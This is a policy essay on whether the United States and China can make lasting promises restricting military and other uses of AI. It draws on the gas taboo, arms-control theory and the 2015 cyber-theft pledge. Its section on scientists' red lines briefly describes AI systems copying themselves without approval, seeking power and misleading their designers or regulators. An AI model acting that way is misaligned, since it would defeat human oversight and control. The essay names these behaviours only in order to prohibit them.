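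*Chemical Warfare* (Brown, 1968), an American officer's study of how the United States made its gas policy between 1919 and 1945, emphasizes that armies were unprepared to use gas. Commanders who had never made it part of their training and plans had little reason to ask for it. *Which Norms Matter?* (Legro, 1997) develops a related argument by comparing gas with two other methods of war that governments tried to limit between the world wars, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. Both of those limits collapsed, unlike the limit on gas. Legro traces the difference mainly to the culture of each armed service, meaning its settled beliefs about how to fight. Air forces built around bombing pressed to bomb, whereas few senior officers anywhere had built a career on gas.

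The violations show that a determined government can quickly overcome a lack of preparation. Italy stocked mustard gas in Eritrea and Somalia before it needed any, and Iraq expanded its chemical industry during a war. Germany also had ample chemical weapons by 1944.

**Moral stigma** is the explanation Price and Tannenwald add, though they do not claim that it worked alone. They argue that public disgust and the legal ban kept gas from becoming an ordinary weapon, and that this also left armies unprepared. Their best evidence is how governments' excuses changed. In 1915 Germany defended gas as no crueller than blowing men apart with shells. Neither Italy nor Iraq later made that argument, and Iraq did not admit to using gas until the last year of its war.

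The stigma against gas was weakest where attackers placed their victims outside the "civilised" world. Italy said that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told a European audience that views on gas differed because Europeans lived on "a civilized continent".

Both sides in Syria denied using gas after the 2013 sarin attack near Damascus, and *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price 2013) argued that the episode was therefore strengthening the taboo on chemical weapons. The denials show that no government wanted to defend using gas. But an attack is easy to deny, and international investigators found that Syria's air force used sarin again in 2017.

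A country's ability to retaliate best predicts whether it suffered gas attacks, while stigma and lack of preparation help to explain why even armies with no retaliation to fear usually refrained. This restraint might not have survived a desperate moment. In the summer of 1940 Britain prepared to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches, which would have been first use and a breach of the Protocol, but the Germans never invaded.

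### Why states went on to ban possession

The Geneva Protocol gave governments a good reason to keep chemical weapons, because they needed stocks to use their right to retaliate. A country with stocks can also quickly break its promise not to use them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 therefore bans making and holding germ weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does the same for chemical ones. Negotiators completed the chemical treaty after Iraq had shown that the Protocol did little to protect a country that could not strike back. Both treaties apply in all circumstances, so a breach by one state does not release the others. Because some chemicals have both military and industrial uses, the chemical treaty defines a weapon largely by its purpose.

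A ban on possession gives other governments something to check before anyone is hurt. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can count shells and visit factories, and by July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which helped to draft it, ran a vast secret weapons programme for most of the two decades after joining.

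Governments cannot take this second step for AI models whose weights are public. As with the Protocol, there will be no forbidden stockpile to find, so the first solid evidence that a government has broken a promise about their use may be the harmful act itself. That makes it more important to agree in advance on how to investigate a breach. Such an agreement does not require a ban on possession. Zanders notes that the United Nations based its 1987 mechanism for investigating alleged chemical attacks on the Protocol.

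Drafters can also choose whether a promise still binds one side after the other breaks it. If it doesn't, each government has a reason to comply, but a false or mistaken accusation can also release both. Italy's complaint about bullets shows how easily a government can find a pretext, and finding one is even easier when nobody is sure who carried out an attack. An unconditional promise avoids this problem, and the victim of a breach could still respond with sanctions, expulsions or the suspension of other agreements.

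### Three other promises about use

#### The convention on environmental modification

From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam, hoping heavier rain would wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. After the operation became public, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a convention, which opened for signature in 1977. It prohibits the hostile use of techniques that manipulate natural processes, such as the weather, if the effects on another party are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". It expressly allows peaceful use, so a country can still seed clouds to help its farmers.

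Of the older treaties, the 1977 Environmental Modification Convention is the closest in form to a promise about AI. It does not restrict a general-purpose technology itself, but forbids hostile uses whose effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". An understanding that the negotiators attached defines "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" as months, or about a season. Both the United States and China are parties.

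No party has made a formal complaint under the Environmental Modification Convention, but this is weak evidence that it works. Nobody has shown how to steer a storm or start an earthquake on command, so states gave up little by agreeing to the ban. The convention also covers only techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", which leaves room for smaller operations, possibly including the cloud seeding that prompted it.

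#### The protocol on blinding lasers

In 1995 states adopted a protocol banning the use of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. No army had yet used such weapons widely, though a Chinese company had offered one for sale and the United States had been developing its own. China joined the protocol in 1998 and the United States in 2009.

The protocol also bans transfers to anyone, including non-state actors, but it does not ban production. Armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs, even though these can damage eyes by accident. Since the ban, no army is known to have used a purpose-built blinding laser in a major battle. Armies gave up little by accepting it, because soldiers have other ways to disable an enemy and every army wanted to protect its own troops' eyes. The phrase "specifically designed", which works for a device built to blind,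 would suit AI badly because a general-purpose model is not designed for any one act.

#### Nuclear no-first-use pledges

In October 1964, on the day of its first nuclear test, China pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. The Soviet Union made a similar pledge in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993. East German military records that came to light after the Cold War showed that Warsaw Pact forces had kept rehearsing early nuclear strikes after the Soviet pledge. Western governments had therefore learned little about Soviet plans from it.

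China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first has been more believable because of how China handled its weapons. For decades it kept a small arsenal and was widely thought to store most warheads apart from their missiles, which suits a country planning to strike second. As China builds more missiles and keeps more of them ready to fire, outsiders lose some of that reassurance, although the pledge itself has not changed. A promise of human control is likewise easier to believe if the government's equipment, orders and training would make it difficult to break.

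### Which conditions carry over to software

Countries refrained from using gas most reliably when the target could retaliate. The United States and China can retaliate against each other, so the same deterrent applies to any act that the victim would notice and trace. It is weaker against hidden acts. Soldiers in 1915 could see which trenches the gas came from, while the victim of a cyberattack may spend months working out who ordered it and may never learn whether a model helped. Smaller countries could not rely on retaliation at all, so drafters should state whether a promise protects only the other signatory or everyone.

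Punishment by outsiders was an unreliable way to enforce bans on the use of weapons. Italy and Iraq used gas openly enough for foreign doctors and investigators to document it, but the governments that could have punished them put other goals first. Third parties can be expected to do even less to enforce a promise between the US and China, the two strongest AI powers.

Simple rules were easier to keep. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that enemies could understand "no gas" without negotiating, whereas a rule allowing some gas would have started arguments about how much, where and against whom. A rule about software can be just as simple when it concerns a distinct act. Whether a human decided to launch a nuclear missile has a yes-or-no answer, at least in principle, unlike whether an army used AI "prudently".

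Legro's comparison with bombers and submarines suggests that restraint also lasted longer when armed forces had not built their plans around a weapon. Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have let software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, so both can rule this out with little loss. They are much less likely to give up AI in intelligence analysis or drones, where their forces already rely on it. Because software spreads quickly through an organisation, negotiators may have only a short time to rule out a use before officers depend on it.

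Of the conditions that helped earlier bans work, the amount of preparation needed to break them carries over least to AI. Chemical warfare required factories, special munitions, protective clothing and trained troops, and a rival had some chance of noticing them. Copying a model takes little time and leaves nothing visible to satellites. For some uses, however, the model is only a small part of the work. Connecting one to missile-warning sensors or a fleet of drones takes engineering, testing and orders to many people, any of whom might object or reveal the plan. A cyberattack or a propaganda campaign needs far less, so a government could begin one soon after deciding to break its promise.

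The earlier bans covered weapons that few people outside governments could make in quantity. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it had needed its own chemists and a purpose-built plant to make it. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a published AI model, and the Geneva Protocol offers no precedent for dealing with private users because it regulates war between states.

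## The 2015 US–China pledge against commercial cyber theft

The closest precedent for a promise about AI is the September 2015 agreement between President Barack Obama and President Xi Jinping that neither government would steal companies' secrets by computer to help its own businesses. Hacking tools had already spread around the world, and neither government offered to give any up, only to stop using them for this one purpose. Private security firms counted Chinese intrusions before and after the agreement, so there is more evidence about compliance than for most of the older bans.

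### What the two governments promised

The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) states that neither government will "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to businesses or whole industries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same sentence in its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), so the two governments' accounts of the pledge did not differ in wording, as their accounts of AI talks have.

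The pledge covers a theft only if a government carried it out or knowingly supported it, and only if the aim was to help business. Both countries could still carry out ordinary spying. In June 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had copied files from its Office of Personnel Management, a theft that affected about 22 million people. American officials blamed China, but the pledge would not have forbidden the theft, because such files help a spy agency rather than a company. According to The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work* (2018), the narrow wording suited Washington, which wanted to keep its own intelligence agencies free to operate.

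The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* reports that the pledge surprised many observers because Beijing had never formally acknowledged conducting cyber operations. The wording did not require Beijing to do so, since a government can promise not to do something without admitting that it ever has.

The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, within the limits of their own laws. A ministerial dialogue would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side responded, and officials could use a hotline to escalate disputes about the requests. The US homeland security secretary and attorney general would lead the American side, and an official of ministerial rank would lead the Chinese side, which would include the ministries for police, state security and justice. The second round of talks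 took place in June 2016, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*. Unlike the trade officials who run the AI dialogue, these officials could order an investigation or an arrest. But their task was to review requests for help, and nobody was responsible for deciding whether a government had broken the promise about theft.

Before the 2015 pledge, the United States had made no progress in persuading allies or adversaries to treat commercial spying as a separate offence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Deal Takes Norm Against Economic Espionage Global*. Within two months of the pledge, Britain had made a similar agreement with China, and G20 leaders had endorsed the rule against commercial cyber theft. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) attributes this spread to the combined influence of the United States and China, and argues that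 Obama had a far better chance of persuading China in direct talks than through the G20.

### The pressure before the pledge

In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant published a report that traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). According to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, which bought Mandiant after the report appeared, the exposure gave American officials public support for confronting Beijing, but Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying weakened their position a few months later.

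In May 2014 American prosecutors indicted five PLA officers, the first time they had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of people behind serious cyberattacks, including the theft of trade secrets. By the end of August, newspapers were reporting that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals.

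Nine days before the summit, Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Xi had already sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's security chief, to Washington for talks. *U.S.-China Cyber-security Agreement Lacks Teeth, Has Holes* (Lemos, 2015) described the result as an eleventh-hour deal. In return for China's promise, Obama did not impose the sanctions. No comparable threat is known to have preceded the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

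### What FireEye counted

FireEye published its study nine months after the pledge. It reviewed activity since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It counted a compromise whenever a group got into a victim's network from outside, and found 262 of them, 182 in American networks and 80 elsewhere. The data came from FireEye's investigations for victims, networks it monitored for customers, and its security products. Its analysts linked intrusions to groups by the tools the hackers used, the hours they worked, the language settings in their software and the targets they chose.

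FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that researchers documented more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. The decline began in earnest in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and intrusions dropped further in the run-up to Xi's visit.

After the pledge, FireEye still saw 13 of the 72 groups it had counted breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. The other 59 had not necessarily stopped. The count of 72 covers more than three years and every region, and some of the other groups were attacking targets in Russia and Asia during those same months.

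The monthly figures also have limits. They count "active" compromises, so an intruder who stayed in a network for a year presumably appears in every month's count. Victims at that time often took months to notice an intruder, so a count for May 2016 published in June would have missed any intrusion not yet discovered. FireEye also saw only part of the world's networks, depending on who its customers were. An advisory council to the State Department raised the possibility that the fall partly reflected this limited view, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *State Department Report Says Chinese Cyber Attacks ‘Ongoing’*.

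Other evidence conflicted with this. CrowdStrike, a rival security firm, said in October 2015 that it had blocked intrusions into seven American technology and drug companies by hackers it linked to the Chinese government, beginning the day after the pledge. The FBI reported a 53 per cent rise in economic espionage by computer from 2014 to 2015, according to The Cipher Brief's *Trust but Verify*. That rise is hard to reconcile with a fall that began in mid-2014, though it may partly reflect more companies going to the FBI after the indictment. The figure is weak evidence about compliance, because most of the period came before the pledge.

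FireEye's count is more believable because the company sells protection against Chinese hackers and had little reason to report a fall in their activity. Security firms complained that the deal had hurt their business, according to the news site CyberScoop. But FireEye had an interest in one explanation for the fall. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, partly credited the embarrassment caused by a 2013 report from Mandiant, the company he had founded.

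Governments had better information but mostly kept it to themselves. The law firm Akin Gump had foreseen this in *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, pointing out that proving a breach in public could expose intelligence sources. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported that when FireEye's study came out, an American official was not ready to say that China was complying. The public debate therefore relied largely on private companies' figures. These companies would be less help with a promise about AI, because they can find an intruder in a customer's network but often cannot tell whether the intruder used an AI model to get in.

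### Judging a theft by its purpose

China's compliance depended on what the hackers wanted the data for, so even a perfect count of intrusions would not have shown whether China was keeping its promise. Four cases, the last three from FireEye's study, show how hard that purpose was to judge.

| Target | What the hackers took or sought | Did the promise forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| US personnel office, before the pledge | Files on government employees | No, this is ordinary spying |
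| American technology company, August 2015 to March 2016 | Data on navigation software | Only if they meant it for a company and not for the armed forces |
| European consulting company, October 2015 to February 2016 | Files on technology used in American military projects | Probably not |
| Four firms in the semiconductor business, April to May 2016 | FireEye saw no theft | Unclear; it depends on what they came for |

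FireEye called the overlap between commercial and security purposes a "gray area" and said it could not firmly classify such cases without seeing how the data were eventually used. An outsider might not learn that for years, if ever. In the semiconductor case, one of its researchers told CyberScoop that the hackers aimed to steal intellectual property, although the company had seen no data leave the networks. FireEye's Laura Galante was more cautious about two American firms that hackers had entered in 2016. Both had government contracts, so the hackers may have been looking for military information, which the pledge did not prohibit them from taking (Carrier Management, 2016).

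The 2014 indictment was hard to classify. emptywheel's *Cyber-Goggles*, a blog post critical of FireEye, objected to calling the case theft of intellectual property, because the victims included a trade union. Prosecutors said the hackers had taken emails about trade disputes as well as technical designs. The 2015 wording may cover such emails as "confidential business information", but a government could reply that it wanted the emails for its own trade negotiations.

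The pledge's wording gave both governments room to deny a breach. Asked about FireEye's findings, China's foreign ministry said that it opposed commercial cyber-espionage "in all forms". An intrusion alone could not disprove this, because it did not establish what the stolen information was for. A ban on using AI for a certain purpose would have the same weakness, because a model can find the same flaw in a company's software whether the user wants to gather intelligence or steal trade secrets.

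### Why the intrusions fell

The pledge cannot have caused the decline, which began more than a year earlier. At most it hastened the decline and helped keep the numbers low. CyberScoop reported that the decline sped up markedly around the announcement, when the threat of sanctions was also greatest. Nobody can separate the effect of the pledge from that of the threat, since China made the pledge under that threat.

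The indictment fits the timing better, since FireEye's count stood above 70 in the month before prosecutors charged the five officers and fell soon afterwards. But Xi was also tightening control over Chinese hackers for his own reasons. In February 2014 he took charge of a new party group on internet security, and his campaign against corruption was stopping officers from using state resources for private gain. In December 2015 he moved the military's cyber forces into a new branch, the Strategic Support Force. An officer who stole designs for a friendly company would have been in trouble under these reforms even without US pressure.

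The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets* reported that some experts believed the hackers had only changed their methods. FireEye found no sign of a coordinated change. One group kept attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another appears to have stopped attacking American organisations, but still used American servers and broke into networks in Taiwan, India and Japan.

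Later evidence suggests that better concealment explains part of the fall. In December 2018 American prosecutors described a hacking campaign, dating from about 2014, against companies that run computer systems for other businesses. Hackers who broke into one such company could reach many of its clients through connections the clients trusted. Investigators watching the clients' networks could easily have missed these intrusions.

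FireEye was probably right that the agreement was "one point amongst dramatic changes" that had been under way for years. The PLA's large and careless campaigns seem to have shrunk because Xi wanted tighter control and because the United States had made the consequences more serious. Xi gave up less than he seemed to by making the promise, since he already wanted much of what it required. Something similar was true of the ban on blinding lasers.

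### How commercial hacking returned

A year after the pledge, the dispute had become much less heated, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. In October 2017, officials of the new Trump administration and their Chinese counterparts said they would keep to the 2015 commitments. The following month, American prosecutors charged three people from Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou, with hacking the engineering group Siemens and two other firms. The prosecutors said the hacking had continued until May 2017.

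In March 2018, after investigating Chinese technology practices, the US Trade Representative accused China of violating the pledge, and the accusation helped to justify new tariffs. The State Department was more careful. In July it said only that it was "monitoring" China's commitment and might seek more dialogue (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). The agreement had no procedure for declaring a breach, so each department could take its own position.

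In September the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a research body, examined China's pledge to the United States and similar ones to Australia and Germany. According to Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, it found that China was clearly or probably in breach of all three. Prosecutors alleged that the two men they charged that December over the attacks on service companies had worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hacking violated China's commitment.

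#### Contractors and the word "knowingly"

Most of the defendants in these later cases were civilians. The three from Boyusec worked for a private company, and prosecutors did not allege in the indictment that the Chinese government was behind the hacking. In 2020 prosecutors charged two other hackers, alleging that they had stolen partly for their own profit and partly for the Ministry of State Security, and that one of the ministry's officers had helped them.

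In 2016, FireEye found military and government units, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals among the groups it tracked, and doubted that the state directed them all to the same degree. The pledge covers only theft that a government conducts or "knowingly" supports. If an intelligence service hires a contractor to spy and the contractor sells company secrets on the side, officials can say they knew nothing about it, and this defence works better the less they asked. Published AI models make such contractors more useful, because a small company can now do work that once took a military unit. A promise that covers only what a government knowingly supports would leave out much of that work.

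#### How long the restraint lasted

The restraint was visible for about a year and a half, and certainly no longer than three years. The hacking of the other victims in the Siemens case and of the service companies was under way before the first tariffs took effect in July 2018, so the tariffs did not end the restraint. Worsening relations did remove China's main reason to return to compliance. China had made its promise to avoid sanctions, but once the United States had imposed tariffs over a long list of complaints, ending the hacking alone would not have got them lifted. The regular talks also stopped, after a single session under Trump in October 2017.

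Neither government formally withdrew from the pledge. In September 2024 the US trade office (USTR) found that China's cyber theft and industrial espionage had continued and in some cases worsened. USTR opened another review of the 2018 tariffs in May 2026, according to RegFollower (2026). A penalty that stays in place for eight years gives the other government little reason to change its behaviour unless it can see which change would end the penalty. Negotiators who want a promise about AI to survive a trade dispute should therefore tie a specific penalty to a breach and state what would lift that penalty.

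## How to choose which uses to restrict

The 2015 pledge restricted a use of hacking that was almost bound to cause trouble. Stolen designs were valuable, contractors could steal them without orders, and a theft for a company looked the same as a theft for the air force. A promise about AI has a better chance if negotiators choose a use that passes five tests:

1. Both governments fear it.
2. Neither would gain much by it.
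3. Governments control who can do it.
4. Officials can tell it apart from uses that remain allowed.
5. A breach would show.

The tests come from research into why states have limited some weapons and left others alone.

### When a promise holds

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should usually be able to find a limit that leaves both better off. They seldom do, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why with a model of two states. One can build a weapon in secret, and the other watches for signs of it. In each period, an attempt to build costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher still detects it with probability τ. A promise not to build can hold without inspections only if

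δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value the agreement creates, which the watcher can share with the other state and withdraw if that state cheats. G is how much better off a cheating state would be with the weapon than after being caught and punished. δ, a number below 1, measures how much the states care about the next period compared with this one. The left side is the cheating state's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

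When cheating can succeed quickly, deterring it requires detecting a larger share of failed attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that cheating costs nothing, the agreement is worth 10 and the weapon would bring 60. If an attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success in each period, the watcher needs to detect only about 10 per cent of failed attempts. If the chance is 10 per cent, the watcher needs to detect about 56 per cent. Copying a model is fast and nearly free, so promises about AI will often resemble the second case.

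When spying isn't enough to check compliance, the state being monitored has to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would then always be possible if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying. In practice they learn much more. Britain resisted arms inspections in the early 1930s because they would have revealed how little war material it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did limit battleships in that period, because spies could check on large ships without inspections. For many other weapons, any inspection thorough enough to satisfy the other side would expose too much.

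Four of the five tests follow from this model. Shared fear raises S, because each state gains more from preventing the use. A small military advantage lowers G. A use that is both distinct and visible raises τ without inspections. The fifth test, government control, does not follow because the model treats each state as a single decision-maker, which is an unsafe assumption once AI models have been published.

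Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that a finished weapon will become known, because its owner wants to use it in bargaining. A promise about how AI is used is different, because some uses may stay hidden. A cyberattack that cuts off the electricity would be obvious, but software that has quietly taken over part of a launch decision may not be.

### Which technologies states have managed to limit

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked which technologies make agreements hardest by comparing 24 that states have used to arm themselves. They rated each on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Wide use makes inspections riskier because an inspector who comes to look at one thing sees many others.

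| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, tanks, aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, modern drones, modern satellites: almost no agreements |

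Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone", where the only agreement they found was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. A technology can also move between groups. American and Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, partly because missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos, and space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

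They expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, because it will look like civilian AI from outside and a state that opened its systems to inspectors could expose much of the rest of its armed forces. They suggest that states might do better to manage behaviour than to limit capabilities, since a rival can observe the effects of an act without inspecting the other state's facilities. However, the rival can then respond only after the damage is done.

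Restricting an act instead of a technology does not remove the difficulty of telling prohibited conduct from permitted conduct. Outsiders could not distinguish commercial cyber theft from permitted spying, for example. Drafters have to test each act separately for this problem.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, adds the question of whether states can comply. Early limits on submarines and bombers, for example, proved impractical in war. Scharre and Lamberth also find that agreements work better when few countries have to join, which favours restricting uses that only the United States, China and a handful of others could attempt. They consider military value the most important influence on whether states want a limit at all.

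Political timing also matters. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, reports her argument that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements between enemies possible. The Lima statement fits this argument because it came eleven days after an American presidential election, but a single case is weak evidence.

### Six candidates compared

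The ratings below are judgements about a promise between the United States and China, covering what each government would do and what it could prevent.

| Use | Do both fear it? | Would neither gain much? | Do governments control who can do it? | Is it distinct from permitted use? | Would a breach show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software deciding to launch nuclear weapons | Yes: a false alarm could start a nuclear war | Mostly: leaders want to keep the decision, unless they expect to die in a first strike | Yes: private users have no nuclear weapons | Mostly: either a person decided or nobody did | No: the software would run inside secret command systems |
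| AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command systems | Yes: the victim could take one for the start of a nuclear strike | Partly: blinding an enemy could help in a war | Mostly: few people outside governments could reach these networks | Partly: sabotage is distinct, but it can start with the same break-in as spying | Partly: damage would show, the attacker might not |
| AI-enabled attacks on civilian infrastructure | Yes: both depend on power, banks and hospitals | No: armed forces want the option in a war | No: criminals already attack hospitals | Partly: the break-in can look like spying, and a power station may also supply a military base | Partly: a blackout shows, the attacker might not |
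| AI help with biological weapons | Yes: an epidemic could reach both | Yes: both have renounced these weapons | No: anyone can question a downloaded model | No: vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions | No: private use leaves little to see, and an outbreak may look natural |
| Autonomous lethal weapons | Partly: both fear accidents, but also falling behind | No: a drone that needs no radio link can fly through jamming | Partly: armed groups can adapt commercial drones | No: the same drone can fly with or without human approval of its targets | Rarely: wreckage seldom shows who chose the target |
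| AI research without human supervision | Partly: leading scientists in both countries do, their governments less clearly | No: faster research could bring an advantage in every field | Partly: companies run it, though the largest projects need big computing sites | No: supervision is a matter of degree | No: it happens on companies' own computers |

The decision to launch nuclear weapons is the strongest candidate for restriction, which helps to explain why Biden and Xi could agree on it. But Scharre and Lamberth point out that a rival probably could not observe restrictions on AI in nuclear command, and no government would let the other side inspect those systems. The promise can survive with so little visibility (a low τ) because there is little temptation to break it (a low G). Nothing makes up for a lack of government control in the same way.

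**Attacks on nuclear command systems** are the best candidate for the next agreement. Commanders have a reason to want the ability to attack these systems, since an enemy who cannot send orders cannot easily fire. But a government that thinks it is losing control of its weapons may decide to use them while it can, probably against the attacker. That danger makes the attack less valuable to both sides. The danger exists whether or not the attacker uses AI, so a promise should cover every cyberattack on these systems, which would also avoid disputes over whether AI was involved.

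Attacks on civilian infrastructure are harder to restrict, because both armed forces prepare for them. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport organisations so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. A government that had done this would not readily give up the option. A narrower promise, such as no attacks on hospitals in peacetime, would require both governments to give up much less, and a breach would be easier to recognise, but the promise still would not cover criminals.

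A further promise between the two governments not to make biological weapons would add little, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids both from making them by any method. The new danger comes from private users, so an agreement would have to commit each government to due diligence in preventing private misuse.

Autonomous weapons are a poor candidate for restriction mainly because both countries want them. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a weapon is autonomous, so Scharre and Lamberth suggest banning a type of machine that outsiders can recognise. States worried about swarms of small drones that choose their own human targets could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software can do. This would make breaches easier to see, but states would have to give up much more, including remotely piloted drones that armies already rely on. According to *Artificial intelligence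 and international security*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, support has grown at the United Nations for a two-tier approach. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, and the second would restrict the rest. States still disagree about which weapons and uses belong in each.

Unsupervised AI research does worst on these tests, although many scientists consider it one of the most serious dangers on the list. The tests identify promises that two rivals could make and keep, but they do not measure how much harm a use could cause. A government that relied on them alone would therefore neglect some of the worst risks.

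### Who has proposed what

Most published lists of AI "red lines" combine rules about what people must never do with AI and rules about what AI systems must never do on their own. The World Economic Forum (2025) makes this distinction. Only rules of the first kind fit a use-based commitment.

#### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five red lines, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

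- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

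All five red lines describe what a system does or can do, and the proposed enforcement focuses on developers. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size, and developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. The scientists repeated that demand later in 2024 in IDAIS's Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Because the red lines mostly limit capabilities, they would come too late for models already published.

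The scientists presented their Beijing list to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by one of the organisers. No government adopted the list, and the officials' enthusiasm is weak evidence that one will.

#### The Global Call

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, began at the United Nations that September. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including the Chinese developer Z.ai. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. Less than four weeks before that deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement.

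The campaign does not endorse particular lines, but it offers ten examples. Six concern uses: nuclear command, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, impersonation of humans, harm to children and mass manipulation. The other four, which it classes as behaviours, concern cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and systems that nobody can shut down. Some examples, such as a ban on the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that could attack infrastructure, would restrict release or deployment rather than use.

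One of the campaign's examples also overstates what the two governments have agreed to. It describes a ban on delegating launch authority "or critical command-and-control decisions" to AI as a principle that the United States and China have accepted, but at Lima they accepted only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A negotiator who treated the wider rule as settled could expect the other side to object.

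The organisers report that the same six subjects came up at every workshop. Four appear in some form in the table above: biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and loss of control. The other two are manipulation and children's safety. This shows that experts and diplomats share many worries, but people who attend a workshop on red lines are more likely than most officials to favour them.

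#### The newest US–China proposals

The proposals closest to the two governments came out in September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit. The Brookings Institution's *Advancing human control of military AI* sets out the views of Melanie Sisson, of Brookings, and Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that both take part in an unofficial dialogue that helps inform official discussions.

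Sisson proposed that only humans should decide to begin an AI-enabled cyberattack on another country's nuclear command and communications or its strategic infrastructure. Jiang proposed that AI should neither decide to use nuclear weapons nor attack nuclear systems autonomously. Jiang also wanted separate protection for energy, finance and health care, and a shared definition of meaningful human control. Both proposals therefore start with the uses that the two governments fear most, and go beyond what they agreed in Lima.

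The proposals on nuclear systems leave a large gap because they restrict only attacks that AI starts by itself. A general could still order an attack. The government under attack would see its warning systems fail and have minutes to respond, without knowing whether a person had given the order. To protect nuclear command from deliberate attack as well, the governments would have to promise not to attack it at all. Armed forces would find that harder to accept, so the rule requiring a human decision might have to come first.

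### The objection that easy promises cost nothing

These tests favour uses that neither government wants, so a sceptic can object that the tests select promises that change nothing. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, draws on the strategist Colin Gray's *House of Cards* (1992) to argue that hostile states do not limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. Even Coe and Vaynman exclude from their model any state that would not build the weapon anyway, because no deal is needed. If states accept only limits they don't mind, an agreement on nuclear launch decisions would merely describe what both governments already do.

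The historical record partly supports this. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that many successful bans cover weapons of little military value, but they cite gas as an exception. Gas is useful if only because it forces an enemy to fight in masks, yet most armies have refrained from using it.

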